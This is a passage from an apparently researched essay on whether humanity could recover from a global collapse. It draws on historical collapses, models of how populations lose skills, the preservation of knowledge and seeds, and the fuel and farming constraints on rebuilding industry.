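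Cahokia, near modern St Louis, is a similar case. According to Kemp, it grew to between 10,000 and 15,000 people after 1050, lost half of them within fifty years, and was empty just over a century later. People avoided the surrounding area, and no Native American society built another city there. So a region can fail to recover for many centuries even when people live nearby and know how to farm. In both cases, though, societies elsewhere kept building towns and states.

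The Black Death is the closest historical match to the pandemic in Rodriguez's first scenario, which kills half of humanity. England's population fell from about 4.8 million in 1348 to 2.6 million in 1351, but the king kept collecting taxes and fighting the French. The survivors had more land each, and labourers' wages rose. The case is only weak support for Rodriguez's view that a society can survive losing half its population, because most English villages grew their own food and had no power grid to maintain. Recovery was also slow. Plague kept returning for three centuries, and the population did not regain its old level until about 1630.

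Losses were much worse in the Americas. Researchers at University College London estimated in 2019 that about 60 million people lived there in 1492 and about 6 million by 1600, though other estimates for 1492 range from under 10 million to over 100 million. Smallpox and measles caused most of the deaths, and war, slavery, forced resettlement and hunger made the epidemics deadlier. A 90% loss over 108 years is a decline of about 2.1% a year. The nuclear war Rodriguez describes would kill the same share of people far more quickly and would also ruin their equipment.

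Many peoples died out, but hundreds of others survived, which is some of the best evidence that a 90% loss does not lead to extinction. Their survival is weaker evidence about recovery, because the conquerors took the best land and forced the survivors to work for them. Nobody can know how quickly Aztec or Inca society would have rebuilt on its own.

### Two islands that became warnings

Rapa Nui, or Easter Island, is famous as a society that destroyed itself. In the usual story, the islanders cut down their trees, went hungry and fought, and their population of about 15,000 crashed in the 1600s. European visitors in the next century estimated that 1,500 to 3,000 people lived there.

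Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues tested this in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* (2024), using the genomes of 15 islanders whose remains are in a Paris museum. Most or all of them were probably born before the 1860s. The researchers used patterns of linked gene variants to estimate how the effective population had changed over a hundred generations. They found a low point at about the time Polynesians settled the island, around 1250, and steady growth after that.

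They then simulated histories with and without a second crash in the 1600s. Crashes that left between 10% and 50% of the islanders alive did not fit the real genomes. The best match had no crash and growth of less than 0.3% a year. This result is more convincing than the disputed claim of an ancient bottleneck of 1,280 people, because the team checked what its method would find with and without a crash. A milder decline is harder to rule out, and the genomes cannot show how much the islanders damaged their forests.

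Easter Island's population did collapse later, after slave raiders from Peru kidnapped a third of the islanders in the 1860s and smallpox followed. About 110 people were left, perhaps 4% of the earlier population. Several thousand Rapanui are alive today.

Norse farmers from Iceland settled in Greenland in about 985, and their society had disappeared by about 1450. The population was perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 at most. They kept cattle and sheep, hunted seals, and sold walrus ivory to Europe. The climate cooled, the ivory trade declined and ships came less often. The smaller of their two settlements was empty by about 1350, and the last written record describes a wedding in 1408. Archaeologists have found little sign of mass death at the end, so many of the last inhabitants may have sailed away. The Inuit, who lived mainly by hunting, remained in Greenland.

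Rapa Nui and Greenland are two of the main cases in Jared Diamond's *Collapse*. Kemp considers small, isolated communities like these a poor guide to the modern world, and he is surely right about the start of a global collapse. They may be a better guide to its later stages, when survivors would live in small groups with little outside contact. One lesson of Greenland would then be that a group can fail where people with different skills do well.

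### Do states become more fragile with age?

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the risk of death. Its main quantity is the *hazard* h(t), the risk that a state which has reached age t will end in the coming year. The share of states that reach age t is then

S(t) = exp(−H(t))

where H(t) is the sum of the yearly hazards up to that age.

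An earlier study of 42 ancient empires found that the risk of collapse did not change with age, so an empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200. Scheffer and colleagues studied 324 states and found that the risk rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. A person's risk of dying, by contrast, keeps doubling every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023).

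Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new state has a 0.1% chance of ending each year, and that this chance rises at a constant rate to 0.5% at age 200 and then stays there. The state has an 82% chance of surviving its first century. If it reaches its second, it has a 67% chance of surviving that one, and it has a 61% chance of surviving each later century it reaches.

The researchers suggest possible reasons for the rise, including environmental damage, growing inequality and increasing complexity. The last would fit Tainter's theory. The website Resilience reports that data on 291 societies in Seshat showed similar results.

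The weakness of these data is that they count very different events as the end of a state. Kemp (2024) explains in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* that the end dates come from common expert opinion and can mark anything from a full collapse to a change of dynasty or the Roman Republic becoming an empire. Kemp, who also worked on the survival study, says that separating collapses from changes of ruler would make the data much more useful.

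The way he chose states may also produce some of the pattern. He included only states whose institutions could work without a charismatic ruler, which would tend to exclude kingdoms that fell apart when their founder died. Short-lived states leave fewer records too, and if many are missing, young states look safer than they were. The finding concerns how governments end, so it has little bearing on whether people survive or rebuild.

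Seshat is better suited to questions about recovery because it follows fixed regions, each roughly 100 kilometres across, as one state replaces another. *The Characteristic Time Scale of Cultural Evolution* (2022) counts more than 370 societies in these regions, most of them complex and settled. The databank therefore has much more information about how kingdoms re-form than about what happens to small bands.

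Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, used radiocarbon dates to compare population declines from 16 regional studies covering the past 30,000 years. Most populations took between one and five centuries to recover, and the slowest took about 2,000 years. Those that had suffered more frequent declines tended to recover faster. Industrial societies have had few such declines, so they might recover more slowly, but the dates don't show why frequent declines went with faster recovery. Perhaps people learned to store food and move in time, or perhaps some ways of life are both easier to disrupt and easier to restart.

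### Were ordinary people better off?

Kemp argues that historians have relied too much on accounts of collapse from the people who lost most by it. Ankhtifi, a provincial governor in Egypt around 2100 BCE, claimed in his tomb inscription that people were so hungry they ate their children. Archaeologists have found signs of drought and conflict from that time, but little evidence of mass death, and commoners' graves became richer and more numerous. Ankhtifi also had a motive to exaggerate, because he used the same inscription to praise himself for saving his people.

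Many early states took grain, labour and soldiers from their subjects and gave little back. Kemp writes that Mycenaean kings were about 6 centimetres taller than peasants, probably because they ate better. Italians under Rome were about 8 centimetres shorter than they would have been if heights had kept rising as before. After the western empire fell, skeletons across Europe became taller and had fewer bad teeth. Kemp thinks people ate more of what they grew once the tax collectors had gone, and caught fewer diseases once they had left the cities.

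His modern example is Somalia, which lost its central government in 1991. A decade later, deaths in childbirth had fallen by 30%, infant deaths by 24% and extreme poverty by almost 20%. The country had improved faster than its neighbours on most measures, but school enrolment and adult literacy had got worse.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Comparing Somalia before the collapse with Somalia ten years later leaves out the famine of 1991 and 1992, which killed between 200,000 and 300,000 people. The survivors also had foreign food aid and money from relatives abroad. Skeletons from after a collapse generally come from people who survived it or were born later, when fewer people shared the land. They could have been healthy even if the collapse killed a great many others, as Kemp partly acknowledges.

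He also treats height inconsistently. He counts taller men after the Black Death as a sign of better lives, but he counts shorter women as one too, arguing that well-fed girls mature earlier and stop growing sooner. That may be true, but height is a weak test of living conditions if either change can count as an improvement.

Evidence from other skeletons is less encouraging. *Urban survival, population dynamics and historical transitions in Thessaloniki (316 BC-AD 1500)* reports that a 20-year-old in the Greek city could expect to live another 24.4 years before Roman rule, 21.9 years under Rome and 20 to 21 in the Byzantine centuries. The first drop fits Kemp's view of empires, but the figure fell to 12.7 years after Byzantine rule ended. Several of the samples lack young children, and one city's cemeteries may not represent a whole region, so this evidence is only a caution.

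Kemp's broad point still holds despite these objections. Many subjects of ancient empires lost little when their rulers fell, and some gained. He does not extend this to the present. Under his "Somalia-Denmark rule", a collapse does more harm the more a state helps its citizens and the more they rely on it. A European of the last ice age used about 4,000 kilocalories of energy a day, including food and firewood. The average European now uses about 230,000, nearly all of it from systems that no household could run alone. Military stockpiles also hold about 10,000 nuclear warheads, and past collapses involved nothing comparable.

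### Would a global collapse follow the old pattern?

When Rome was at its height, about 90% of its people lived in the countryside, and most of them could feed themselves without the imperial government. Today more than half of humanity lives in towns and cities, and only about a quarter of the world's workers farm. For this reason, Tainter expected an industrial collapse to cause an overwhelming loss of life, although he generally describes collapse as relieving people of the burden of supporting a complex society. But Rodriguez points out that many people still live by subsistence farming. Past collapses are therefore a poor guide to how many people would die, though they are more useful for judging whether some would keep farming.

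A more serious problem with the comparison is that a global collapse might leave no intact neighbours. Constantinople kept Roman law and Greek books while western Europe lost many of them, and Greeks could relearn writing from Phoenicians. After a global collapse, survivors could get such help only if a region like Australia kept its systems running.

Tainter went further and predicted that no country could now collapse on its own, because a neighbour would absorb it or a lender would rescue it, so the next collapse would have to be worldwide. The first part soon proved wrong when Somalia spent years without a central government and nobody annexed it. His other point, that closely linked societies can fall together, fits the Late Bronze Age well.

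The historical record can make collapses look deadlier than they were, because official writers exaggerated the suffering and archaeologists can mistake people who moved away for people who died. But, as with founder groups, the societies that died out are the least likely to be counted, so the known cases probably make recovery look more certain than it was.

Even if historians had found 20 independent collapses and every region had eventually recovered, the risk of never recovering could still be substantial. If that risk were f for each collapse, the chance of seeing 20 recoveries in a row would be (1 − f)²⁰. This is about 5% when f is 14%, so 20 recoveries could not confidently rule out a risk that high. Real recoveries were also not independent, because people in one region kept learning from another or moving into it. There are no past cases of the whole world collapsing at once.

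Scheffer told the University of Exeter that modern societies cannot expect to be immune to whatever brought down earlier states. He may well be right about the causes, but past collapses are a weaker guide to recovery, because none of the societies in these histories had industry. Historians still disagree about why industry arose at all. Past survivors rebuilt farming, towns, trade and government, usually within a few centuries and with neighbours to learn from. Small, isolated groups may lose even simple skills, as some archaeologists believe happened in Tasmania.

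## Keeping the knowledge that survivors would need

Losing knowledge could raise both the probability that every remaining group dies out, P(X | T, C, D), and the probability that survivors never regain industry, P(N | T, C, D, not X). Survivors who cannot tell a safe plant from a poisonous one may not live through the first year after a collapse. A village that has forgotten how to make antibiotics or electric motors can last for centuries, but its descendants will find it harder to rebuild.

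### Explorers who starved where others lived well

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses lost expeditions to show how much people depend on what earlier generations worked out. The men of the Franklin expedition, who died in the Arctic after ice trapped their ships in 1846, were fit, trained and well supplied. Inuit families lived in the same region by hunting seals. A hunter had to find a breathing hole hidden under snow, wait beside it without frightening the seal, and strike with a harpoon whose head came loose on a line. To melt ice, the family needed a stone lamp that burned seal fat, because there was almost no wood. A newcomer who had learned all but one of these skills could still die.

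In Australia in 1861, the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ate nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people also ate, but failed to prepare it safely. They ate plenty of it and still wasted away, probably because an enzyme in it destroyed their vitamin B1. Their companion John King lived because the Yandruwandha took him in. About 300 men of the Narváez expedition marched into Florida in 1528, and the four who reached Mexico City eight years later had lived among indigenous peoples on the way.

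These survivors had teachers, and Rodriguez expects many people to have them after a collapse, since so many subsistence farmers would still be alive. She guesses that 5% to 25% of people with no experience of farming or foraging could live on leftovers during the grace period while they learned. Her check of a survival guide, the *SAS Survival Handbook*, is less convincing because she looked up facts that Henrich had already identified as important, whereas a starving reader would not know which page mattered. Leftover tools such as lighters are a more reliable help because anyone can use them, although a lighter works only until its fuel runs out.

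### A model of how skills disappear

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, proposed that a population can also lose skills it has had for generations if too few people are learning them. His example is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians used about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and multipronged fishing spears. At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago, after which bone tools disappeared from the record.

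In the model, each learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group, and most fall short. Let a be the amount by which a typical copy falls short, b the spread of the copies around that level, and N the number of learners. The copies follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of unusually good results. The best of N people is then, on average, b(e + ln N) above the group's most common level of skill, where e is a constant of about 0.577 (not the 2.718 that usually goes by that letter). The next generation aims at that person and typically ends up lower by a, so

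change in average skill = −a + b(e + ln N)

Skill holds steady when the right-hand side is zero, which means that ln N = a/b − e. The critical number of learners is therefore

N* = exp(a/b − e)

If a is eight times b, N* is exp(7.423), or about 1,670. With fewer learners, the best one is usually not good enough to make up for what everyone else loses in copying.

N counts only the people learning a particular skill. Henrich starts with an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians, halves it because men and women did different work, then leaves out children and perhaps old people, which gives 800 to 1,000. The last column below assumes the same proportions.

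| a ÷ b (how hard the skill is to copy) | Learners needed | Total population needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | 330–420 |
| 6 | 230 | 910–1,130 |
| 7 | 620 | 2,500–3,100 |
| 8 | 1,670 | 6,700–8,400 |
| 9 | 4,550 | 18,000–23,000 |
| 10 | 12,400 | 49,000–62,000 |

A group of a thousand survivors, enough to meet even Rodriguez's highest figure for a minimum viable population, would have 200 to 250 learners and could keep skills with a ratio of up to about 6. If all 800,000 survivors of her worst case shared what they knew, they could keep skills with a ratio above 12. Contact between groups would therefore matter a great deal, and if fear of infection kept them apart, they would lose knowledge as well as partners.

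Nobody has measured a or b for a real craft, so these thresholds are only illustrations. Henrich hoped that archaeologists who make ancient tools by hand would estimate a and b. The Tasmanians lived with their small toolkit for thousands of years, which suggests that a group can lose a lot of technology without dying out.

### Does population size really matter?

Islands make a good test of whether population size affects technology because the sea limits contact. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010) compared fishing tools across ten Pacific societies at about the time Europeans first arrived. Hawaii, with about 275,000 people, had 71 kinds, and Malekula, with 1,100, had 13. But the link is loose, since the Trobriand Islands had more people than Yap but only 19 kinds of tools to Yap's 43. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial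 Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) also found that larger populations had more varied and complex tools, among 40 farming and herding peoples.

Hunter-gatherers fit the theory less well. In *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity*, the anthropologist Dwight Read pointed to two Inuit groups in Greenland that used complex tools although each had only a few hundred people. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues found eight studies that had tested population size alongside a rival explanation. Only two, both on peoples who grew food, supported the theory. Five of the others found more complex tools where the food supply was riskier.

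Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied later that year, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, that such studies measure the wrong population. The model concerns everyone who shares information, and a band of 300 that regularly meets its neighbours may belong to a pool of thousands. This is a fair point, but it makes the theory hard to test, because archaeologists can rarely tell who was in contact with whom.

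One of Read's own examples shows why contact matters. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many older people among the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland, and the group lost the kayak, the bow and the fishing spear. It survived without them for about forty years, and recovered the skills only when Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught the group again.

Vaesen and colleagues also dispute what happened in Tasmania. Bone points are the only artefact that Tasmanians certainly stopped making. To make one, a person breaks a long bone and rubs the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on making baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are all harder to make. This counts against the model, which predicts that the hardest skills will decline first.

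Their other main objection is that children in small societies learn mostly from their parents, and not from the best craftsman around. If people copied only their parents, population size would make no difference. But Henrich's original paper also considers learners who copy the best person only a proportion p of the time. The formula becomes

change in average skill = p(−a + b(e + ln N))

so skills change more slowly, but the critical number stays the same. This version assumes that copying a parent costs no skill on average. If children also fell short of their parents, it would take a larger population to keep the skill.

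Laboratory results are mixed too. In a 2013 study described in Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, Maxime Derex's team put 366 male students in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. After watching a video, each student drew arrowheads or fishing nets in a computer game for 15 rounds, and saw his teammates' designs and scores after each round. The groups of 8 and 16 ended with tools at least as good as those in the video. Andersson and Read reanalysed the data in *Group size and cultural complexity* (2014) and concluded that larger groups had done worse.

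Derex and Mesoudi, in *Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures*, count five experiments from four research groups that found a benefit from larger groups. A later experiment, reported in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), found no such benefit. People who could study one earlier paper plane improved on it over the generations, but those who could study two or four did not, perhaps because they had too much to remember. None of these experiments comes close to testing what happens to a craft over a century.

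Small populations probably lose difficult skills more easily, but whether people still need a skill and whether they have neighbours may matter just as much. Derex and Mesoudi report that in models where people can combine ideas, inventions accumulate fastest when groups meet occasionally, because constant contact makes everyone do things the same way and isolation lets skills die out. Survivors in scattered villages that traded now and then might therefore keep more skills than we would expect from their numbers.

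### What specialists know and books leave out

A Tasmanian adult could probably do most of what other adults of the same sex could do. Industrial societies divide their knowledge among thousands of occupations, so they know far more in total, but fewer people know each piece. In *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword*, Ben-Oren, Kolodny and Creanza (2023) simulated two populations of 800 people that each knew how to make about 2,500 tools. In one, everybody had the same knowledge, while the other was made up of ten guilds that shared none. When their sizes varied between 600 and 1,000 people, the unspecialised population always kept at least 2,140 tools, but the specialised one fell as low as 1,520. A guild of ten people sometimes lost everything it knew.

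The losses after a global catastrophe would be far larger. Suppose 10,000 people worldwide can run a particular industrial process. If a disaster kills 90% of people at random, about 1,000 specialists remain. If it kills 99.99%, one remains on average, and there is a 37% chance that none does. The chance of losing them all could be higher still, because experts tend to live near the same few factories or universities.

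Written instructions would replace only part of what they knew. *Tacit knowledge* is what people know how to do but have not put into words, such as judging by touch whether dough is ready. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. No laboratory succeeded using published articles alone, and every one that built a working laser had learned from people who already had one.

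Experts sometimes do not know what makes a process work. In the 2000s American engineers tried to restart production of Fogbank, a secret material for nuclear warheads that the country had stopped making about a decade earlier. They had few records, and most of the experienced staff had left. Their batches failed until they discovered that the old process had depended on an impurity in one ingredient, which modern purification removed. The original workers had never known that the impurity mattered. The work took years, even though the engineers had money, laboratories and a working industry around them.

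### Making penicillin again

Alexander Fleming described penicillin in a journal in 1929, but for nearly twelve years nobody made enough of it to treat a patient properly. It broke down when chemists tried to extract it. A team at Oxford solved this by chilling the fluid in which the mould had grown, making it acidic, shaking it with a solvent, and quickly washing the penicillin back into slightly alkaline water. In February 1941 they gave it to a policeman who was dying of an infection. He improved for several days, but the penicillin ran out and he died.

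A survivor with a good textbook would know all this and could skip years of failed experiments, but would still need a good strain of mould and the practice to keep other microbes out of a culture for a week. The Oxford team needed about 2,000 litres of mould fluid to treat one serious case. American researchers later found a better mould on a cantaloupe and bred it until it produced hundreds of times as much penicillin. With a strain that gave 400 times the yield, the same treatment would take about five litres. A sealed tube of that mould might therefore be more useful to a village than a shelf of chemistry books.

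During the German occupation of the Netherlands, a yeast factory in Delft secretly made penicillin with only scraps of information about the work in Britain and America. Its staff already knew how to grow microbes in bulk, and they could test hundreds of moulds from a Dutch collection. Their success suggests that a team with the right skills can fill large gaps in the instructions, but people who have only instructions face a much harder task.

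The first generation could pass on such skills only by using them. A microbiologist might teach three apprentices to grow the mould, but the village would have to feed all four while they worked, and the apprentices would need patients and equipment to keep practising after the teacher died. Handwashing and boiling water are easier to hand down, because everybody can practise them daily. Reading is less secure, because farming families who never opened a book might stop teaching their children to read. Mycenaean scribes lost their script when nobody needed palace accounts.

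### How long books and disks last

Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries in the world, in a draft written in 2019 and 2020 that she warns is probably wrong in places. About 700,000 are in countries with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally. Some 80,000 are in countries that are unlikely to be in a nuclear war and have very dry regions, where books could last for centuries. Many of these 80,000 must be small, and not all are in the dry regions, but a few hundred good ones would hold most of the basic science and medicine that survivors could use.

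The lifetimes below are rough and depend heavily on heat and damp.

| Medium | How long it might last without special care | What a reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Acidic paper, in most books from about 1850 to the 1980s | 50 to 100 years before it turns brittle | Daylight |
| Acid-free or rag paper | Several centuries if dry | Daylight |
| Modern microfilm | Up to about 500 years if cool and dry | A strong lens and a light |
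| Magnetic tape | 10 to 30 years | A matching drive and a computer |
| Hard disks and memory sticks | A few years to a few decades | A working computer |

Most digital records would therefore be gone within a generation or two, unless survivors kept some computers running and copied the files. Paper lasts longer, and survivors could copy it by hand. Suppose a town chooses 1,000 books of 300 pages each. One copyist writing ten pages a day, 300 days a year, would take a century to copy them all, so ten copyists could finish in a decade. A town of 10,000 could probably spare ten people for this work, but a band of 100 could not.

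Rodriguez considers two cases in which people lost a useful skill even though they had examples of it. Torres Islanders in Vanuatu lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes, and Europeans largely stopped making concrete although Roman buildings still stood around them. She thinks modern survivors are better protected because they have books. But the Roman architect Vitruvius had written down how to make concrete with lime and volcanic ash, and monks copied his work throughout the Middle Ages. To use written instructions, people also need the materials, the money and a reason to try.

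### Stores made for restarting a society

Dartnell's rebuilding guide, *The Knowledge*, starts with what survivors could scavenge and works up to soap, glass, acids and electricity. It explains, for example, how to bake wood in a sealed metal container and cool the vapours to get acetic acid, acetone, methanol and tar. With such a guide, survivors would know which discoveries to aim for and could avoid methods that don't work. Rodriguez finds most of the book's steps achievable, but she is not an independent judge because Dartnell supervised her work.

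The book's examples also show its limits. Prisoners in the Second World War built radios from razor blades, pencils and cigarette-pack foil, but some of them had been radio operators or engineers, and they often salvaged the earphones. Rodriguez mentions a man who built a complete metalworking shop in the 1980s from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap. He was already a machinist, so his shop shows that the materials are sufficient but is little evidence of what a beginner could do with them.

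Seed vaults preserve crop varieties that survivors could not recreate from written descriptions. The largest, on the Norwegian island of Spitsbergen, holds more than 1.3 million samples at −18°C inside a frozen mountain. Researchers who had lost access to their seed bank in Aleppo during the Syrian war withdrew seeds from the vault in 2015 and grew new stocks in Lebanon and Morocco. But a typical sample contains only about 500 seeds, or some 20 grams of wheat. If each harvest yielded twenty times the seed sown, the fourth would yield 3.2 tonnes, enough to plant about 30 hectares. Survivors would do better to look for seed in barns and on small farms first. The vault would be most useful later, when breeders needed a trait such as resistance to a new disease, provided that people could still reach the Arctic by sea.

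People who plan archives tend to put durability ahead of access. Soon after the Second World War, James Conant, the president of Harvard, asked the university's chief librarian about microfilming the record of civilisation and burying ten copies around the country. The librarian drew up a plan for 500,000 volumes, or 250 million pages. They dropped it because they feared a public panic and thought that libraries in university towns would probably survive anyway. In 2020 the software company GitHub stored 21 terabytes of program code on film in an old mine on Spitsbergen, but the code would be of little use to anyone without a computer. Thousands of cheap manuals, printed in the local language and kept in village schools and clinics, would probably help more people than a single well-preserved archive.

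A *recovery kit* would combine instructions with the objects that are hardest to make. One good candidate is a long, accurately threaded lathe screw. Rodriguez notes that the first precise metal screws took 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement, but anyone who has one can use it to cut many more. Other candidates are lenses, thermometers, measuring gauges, freeze-dried moulds and seed suited to the local climate. Such a kit might let a town restore clean water, basic medicine and a simple workshop, but not a computer-chip factory, which needs hundreds of suppliers and thousands of people who have worked together for years. Before anyone pays for thousands of kits, a few dozen untrained volunteers could test one by seeing what they can make with it in a year.

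## Rebuilding farming and industry

A village with a good lathe and a shelf of manuals could mend its pumps and ploughs, but it could not run a steelworks. Farmers would first have to grow much more than they ate, so that other people could do other work. Those people would need heat and mechanical power, then metals, basic chemicals, accurate machine tools and electricity, and eventually enough customers to keep thousands of specialists in business. Old buildings, machines and scrap would make some of these steps far easier than they were the first time, but others would be harder because people have already used the most accessible fuel and ore.

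### Growing more than farmers eat

After the last ice age ended about 11,700 years ago, people in several parts of the world independently took up farming within roughly 5,000 years of one another. Rodriguez infers that people had not farmed earlier because they lacked a stable, mild climate, not because farming depended on a rare idea. She would expect survivors who had lost farming to recover it within years if the climate stayed suitable.

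The first farmers in the Near East took about 2,000 years to get from early attempts to established farming, partly because they had to breed their crops. Wild wheat scatters its grain as soon as it ripens, and the wild ancestor of maize has ears about as long as a finger, with a dozen or fewer hard kernels. Survivors would start with seed that farmers had improved for thousands of years. They would have to keep planting it, though, since maize cannot spread its own seed and would soon vanish from an abandoned field. One commenter replying to Rodriguez imagines a disaster that wipes out the whole grass family, including wheat, rice and maize, and thinks only the Andean civilisation, of all past agricultural ones, could have managed without them.

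Crops also need nitrogen, potassium and phosphorus. Manure supplies nitrogen and wood ash supplies potassium, but Rodriguez considers phosphorus the hardest to replace because so much of it washes away. Crushed bones could supply enough for small-scale farming, but large-scale farming would need mines again. She expects phosphorus to last at least several centuries. A commenter objects that miners take the easiest deposits first, so a later society would have to pay more for it. Villages might be barely affected because they could compost human waste and return it to the fields. A tonne of wheat takes about 3.5 kilograms of phosphorus out of the soil, and the four or so people who live on it for a year excrete about 2 kilograms. Large cities would find this recycling much harder.

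Rodriguez thinks one farm worker using the tools and crop rotations of eighteenth-century Britain could support five other people. This may be slightly too high, since about a fifth of British workers still farmed in 1850 and the country imported some of its food. At Rodriguez's ratio, about 83% of workers could do something other than farm, compared with 20% to 50% in most pre-industrial societies.

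### Farming in a hotter world

Rodriguez has grown less optimistic since she wrote her draft, mainly because of the risk of extreme warming. Carbon dioxide levels take hundreds of thousands of years to return to normal, so if heat made farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, survivors could not wait for the climate to cool.

Warming depends on how much fossil fuel people burn before a collapse. Halstead (2023), in *Climate Change & Longtermism*, estimates that recoverable fossil fuels contain 1 to 3 trillion tonnes of carbon. Parker and Mainelli (2024), in *What happens if we 'burn all the carbon'?*, estimate that burning the proven reserves of 2022 would release 4,777 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, which contains about 1.3 trillion tonnes of carbon, near the bottom of Halstead's range. In Halstead's worst case, in which people burn everything recoverable, the most likely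 warming is 7°C, with a one in six chance of more than 9.5°C. Under the policies in place when he wrote, he expected about 2.7°C and gave 4°C a chance of around 5%.

The philosopher William MacAskill acknowledges in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that nobody knows much about farming in a world 7°C hotter (quoted in Schliesser, 2022, *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1*). He expects terrible heat and drought in the tropics but finds it hard to see how even this could lead directly to collapse. Survivors of a collapse would be worse placed than the farmers he has in mind, because they would have no new crop varieties, powered irrigation or imported grain. But there would be far fewer of them, and they could move towards the poles. Canada and Siberia would have longer growing seasons, though much of the soil there is poor.

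Survivors could probably live with 2.7°C of warming, though it would make rebuilding harder. They might not be able to live with 7°C, but industry would have to burn fossil fuels heavily for many more decades to cause that much warming, and a collapse would stop most of the burning. A collapse soon would therefore leave survivors with a milder climate and more coal than a collapse two centuries from now.

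### How much coal and oil is left

In a 2015 essay for the online magazine *Aeon*, Dartnell asked whether a society could industrialise without coal, oil and gas. Smelting metal, making glass and roasting the ingredients of concrete all take a great deal of heat, most of which now comes from these fuels. According to the Long Now Foundation's *how hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch*, his answer was "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult".

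He is surely right that people have already used up the crude oil that was easiest to extract, a point quoted by Lall (2015) in *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?*. In 1859 drillers in Pennsylvania struck oil 21 metres down. Many wells today are kilometres deep, and survivors could not drill them with tools made in a village forge.

Much more coal is still within reach. The American government estimates that the United States alone has about 95 billion tonnes of recoverable coal that miners could dig from the surface. Britain mined very roughly 2 billion tonnes between 1700 and 1850, so this would be enough to fuel the early industrial revolution more than forty times. Rodriguez gives the example of North Antelope Rochelle in Wyoming, the world's largest coal mine, which produced about 100 million tons in 2018. That was twice as much coal as all of Britain produced in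 1850, but only about one and a half times as much energy, because Wyoming coal holds about three quarters as much energy per tonne as British coal.

Survivors could not run such a mine with giant excavators and mile-long trains, as its owners do. But an abandoned pit would leave a thick seam exposed, and people could dig it with picks unless the pit had flooded or the coal had caught fire. They would then have to move the coal a long way over land, because Wyoming, unlike Newcastle, is far from the sea and from any large navigable river. Much of the coal that survivors would have is in places where the first industrialists would not have mined.

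The world now mines nearly 9 billion tonnes of coal a year, a little under 1% of its reserves. MacAskill argues for leaving accessible coal in the ground, partly so that survivors of a collapse could use it. Clover (2022), in a review titled *William MacAskill*, expects many people to find this reason for cutting emissions absurd or too abstract. MacAskill has also suggested buying a coal mine to keep it closed. *Should we buy coal mines?* puts the cost of a 20-year lease on North Antelope Rochelle at more than $6 billion, including lost royalties and cleaning up the land, and notes that American law requires holders of federal leases to mine them or give them up. One commenter on that piece guessed that industry would have a 5% chance of not recovering after a collapse, and that doubling the available fossil fuels would lower this only to 4.75%. Another thought it would be cheaper to buy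 coal and store it.

Rodriguez thinks there are enough fuels and minerals for one recovery or even a few, but is much less sure about many.

### What wood, water and wind could replace

Before coal, nearly all heat came from plants. Campop (2024), a Cambridge population history group, uses the historian Tony Wrigley's term "organic economy" for an economy in which food, fodder, firewood and wool all competed for land. A tonne of coal gives about as much heat as two tonnes of wood, according to a rule of thumb in *The Truth About Energy*. If a hectare of temperate woodland grows 4 tonnes of dry wood a year, it can replace 2 tonnes of coal each year. Replacing the roughly 50 million tonnes that Britain mined in 1850 would take 25 million hectares of woodland, more than the area of Great Britain.

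The world as a whole has far more room. A tenth of its forests, cut no faster than they grew, could yield about 1.6 billion tonnes of wood a year at the same rate. That would replace roughly 800 million tonnes of coal, about as much as the world mined in 1900. But a forest's fuel is spread over thousands of square kilometres, and people would have to cut and haul it.

Ironmaking is the best use for scarce wood. Charcoal, made by heating wood with little air, burns hot enough to smelt iron and is cleaner than coal. *Iron, How Did They Make It?* (2020) describes wood as by far the largest input to pre-industrial ironmaking, by a factor of about ten. Better furnaces reduced the amount needed. Smil (2017), in *Energy and Civilization*, reports that an eighteenth-century blast furnace used less than a tenth as much charcoal per tonne of metal as an early medieval one. By the late nineteenth century,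 the better furnaces needed about one tonne of charcoal, made from around four tonnes of wood, for each tonne of iron. At that rate, a hectare of woodland could supply enough charcoal for about one tonne of iron a year, and Britain could have made all its iron of 1850 with about a tenth of its land under trees.

Brazil still makes millions of tonnes of iron a year with charcoal, much of it from fast-growing eucalyptus plantations. Charcoal crumbles under a heavy load, so furnaces that burn it have to be smaller than those that burn coke.

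Survivors could use water and wind for mechanical power. Many of Britain's first cotton factories ran on waterwheels. Rodriguez cites a traditional windmill that produced over 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year after researchers fitted it with a generator. That is an average of nearly 6 kilowatts, enough for about five American homes. A single fossil-fuel power station can deliver about a million kilowatts, as much as about 175,000 of these windmills. Matching that output with solar panels would take 10 to 100 square kilometres of them, according to *The Physics of Sustainability* (2025).

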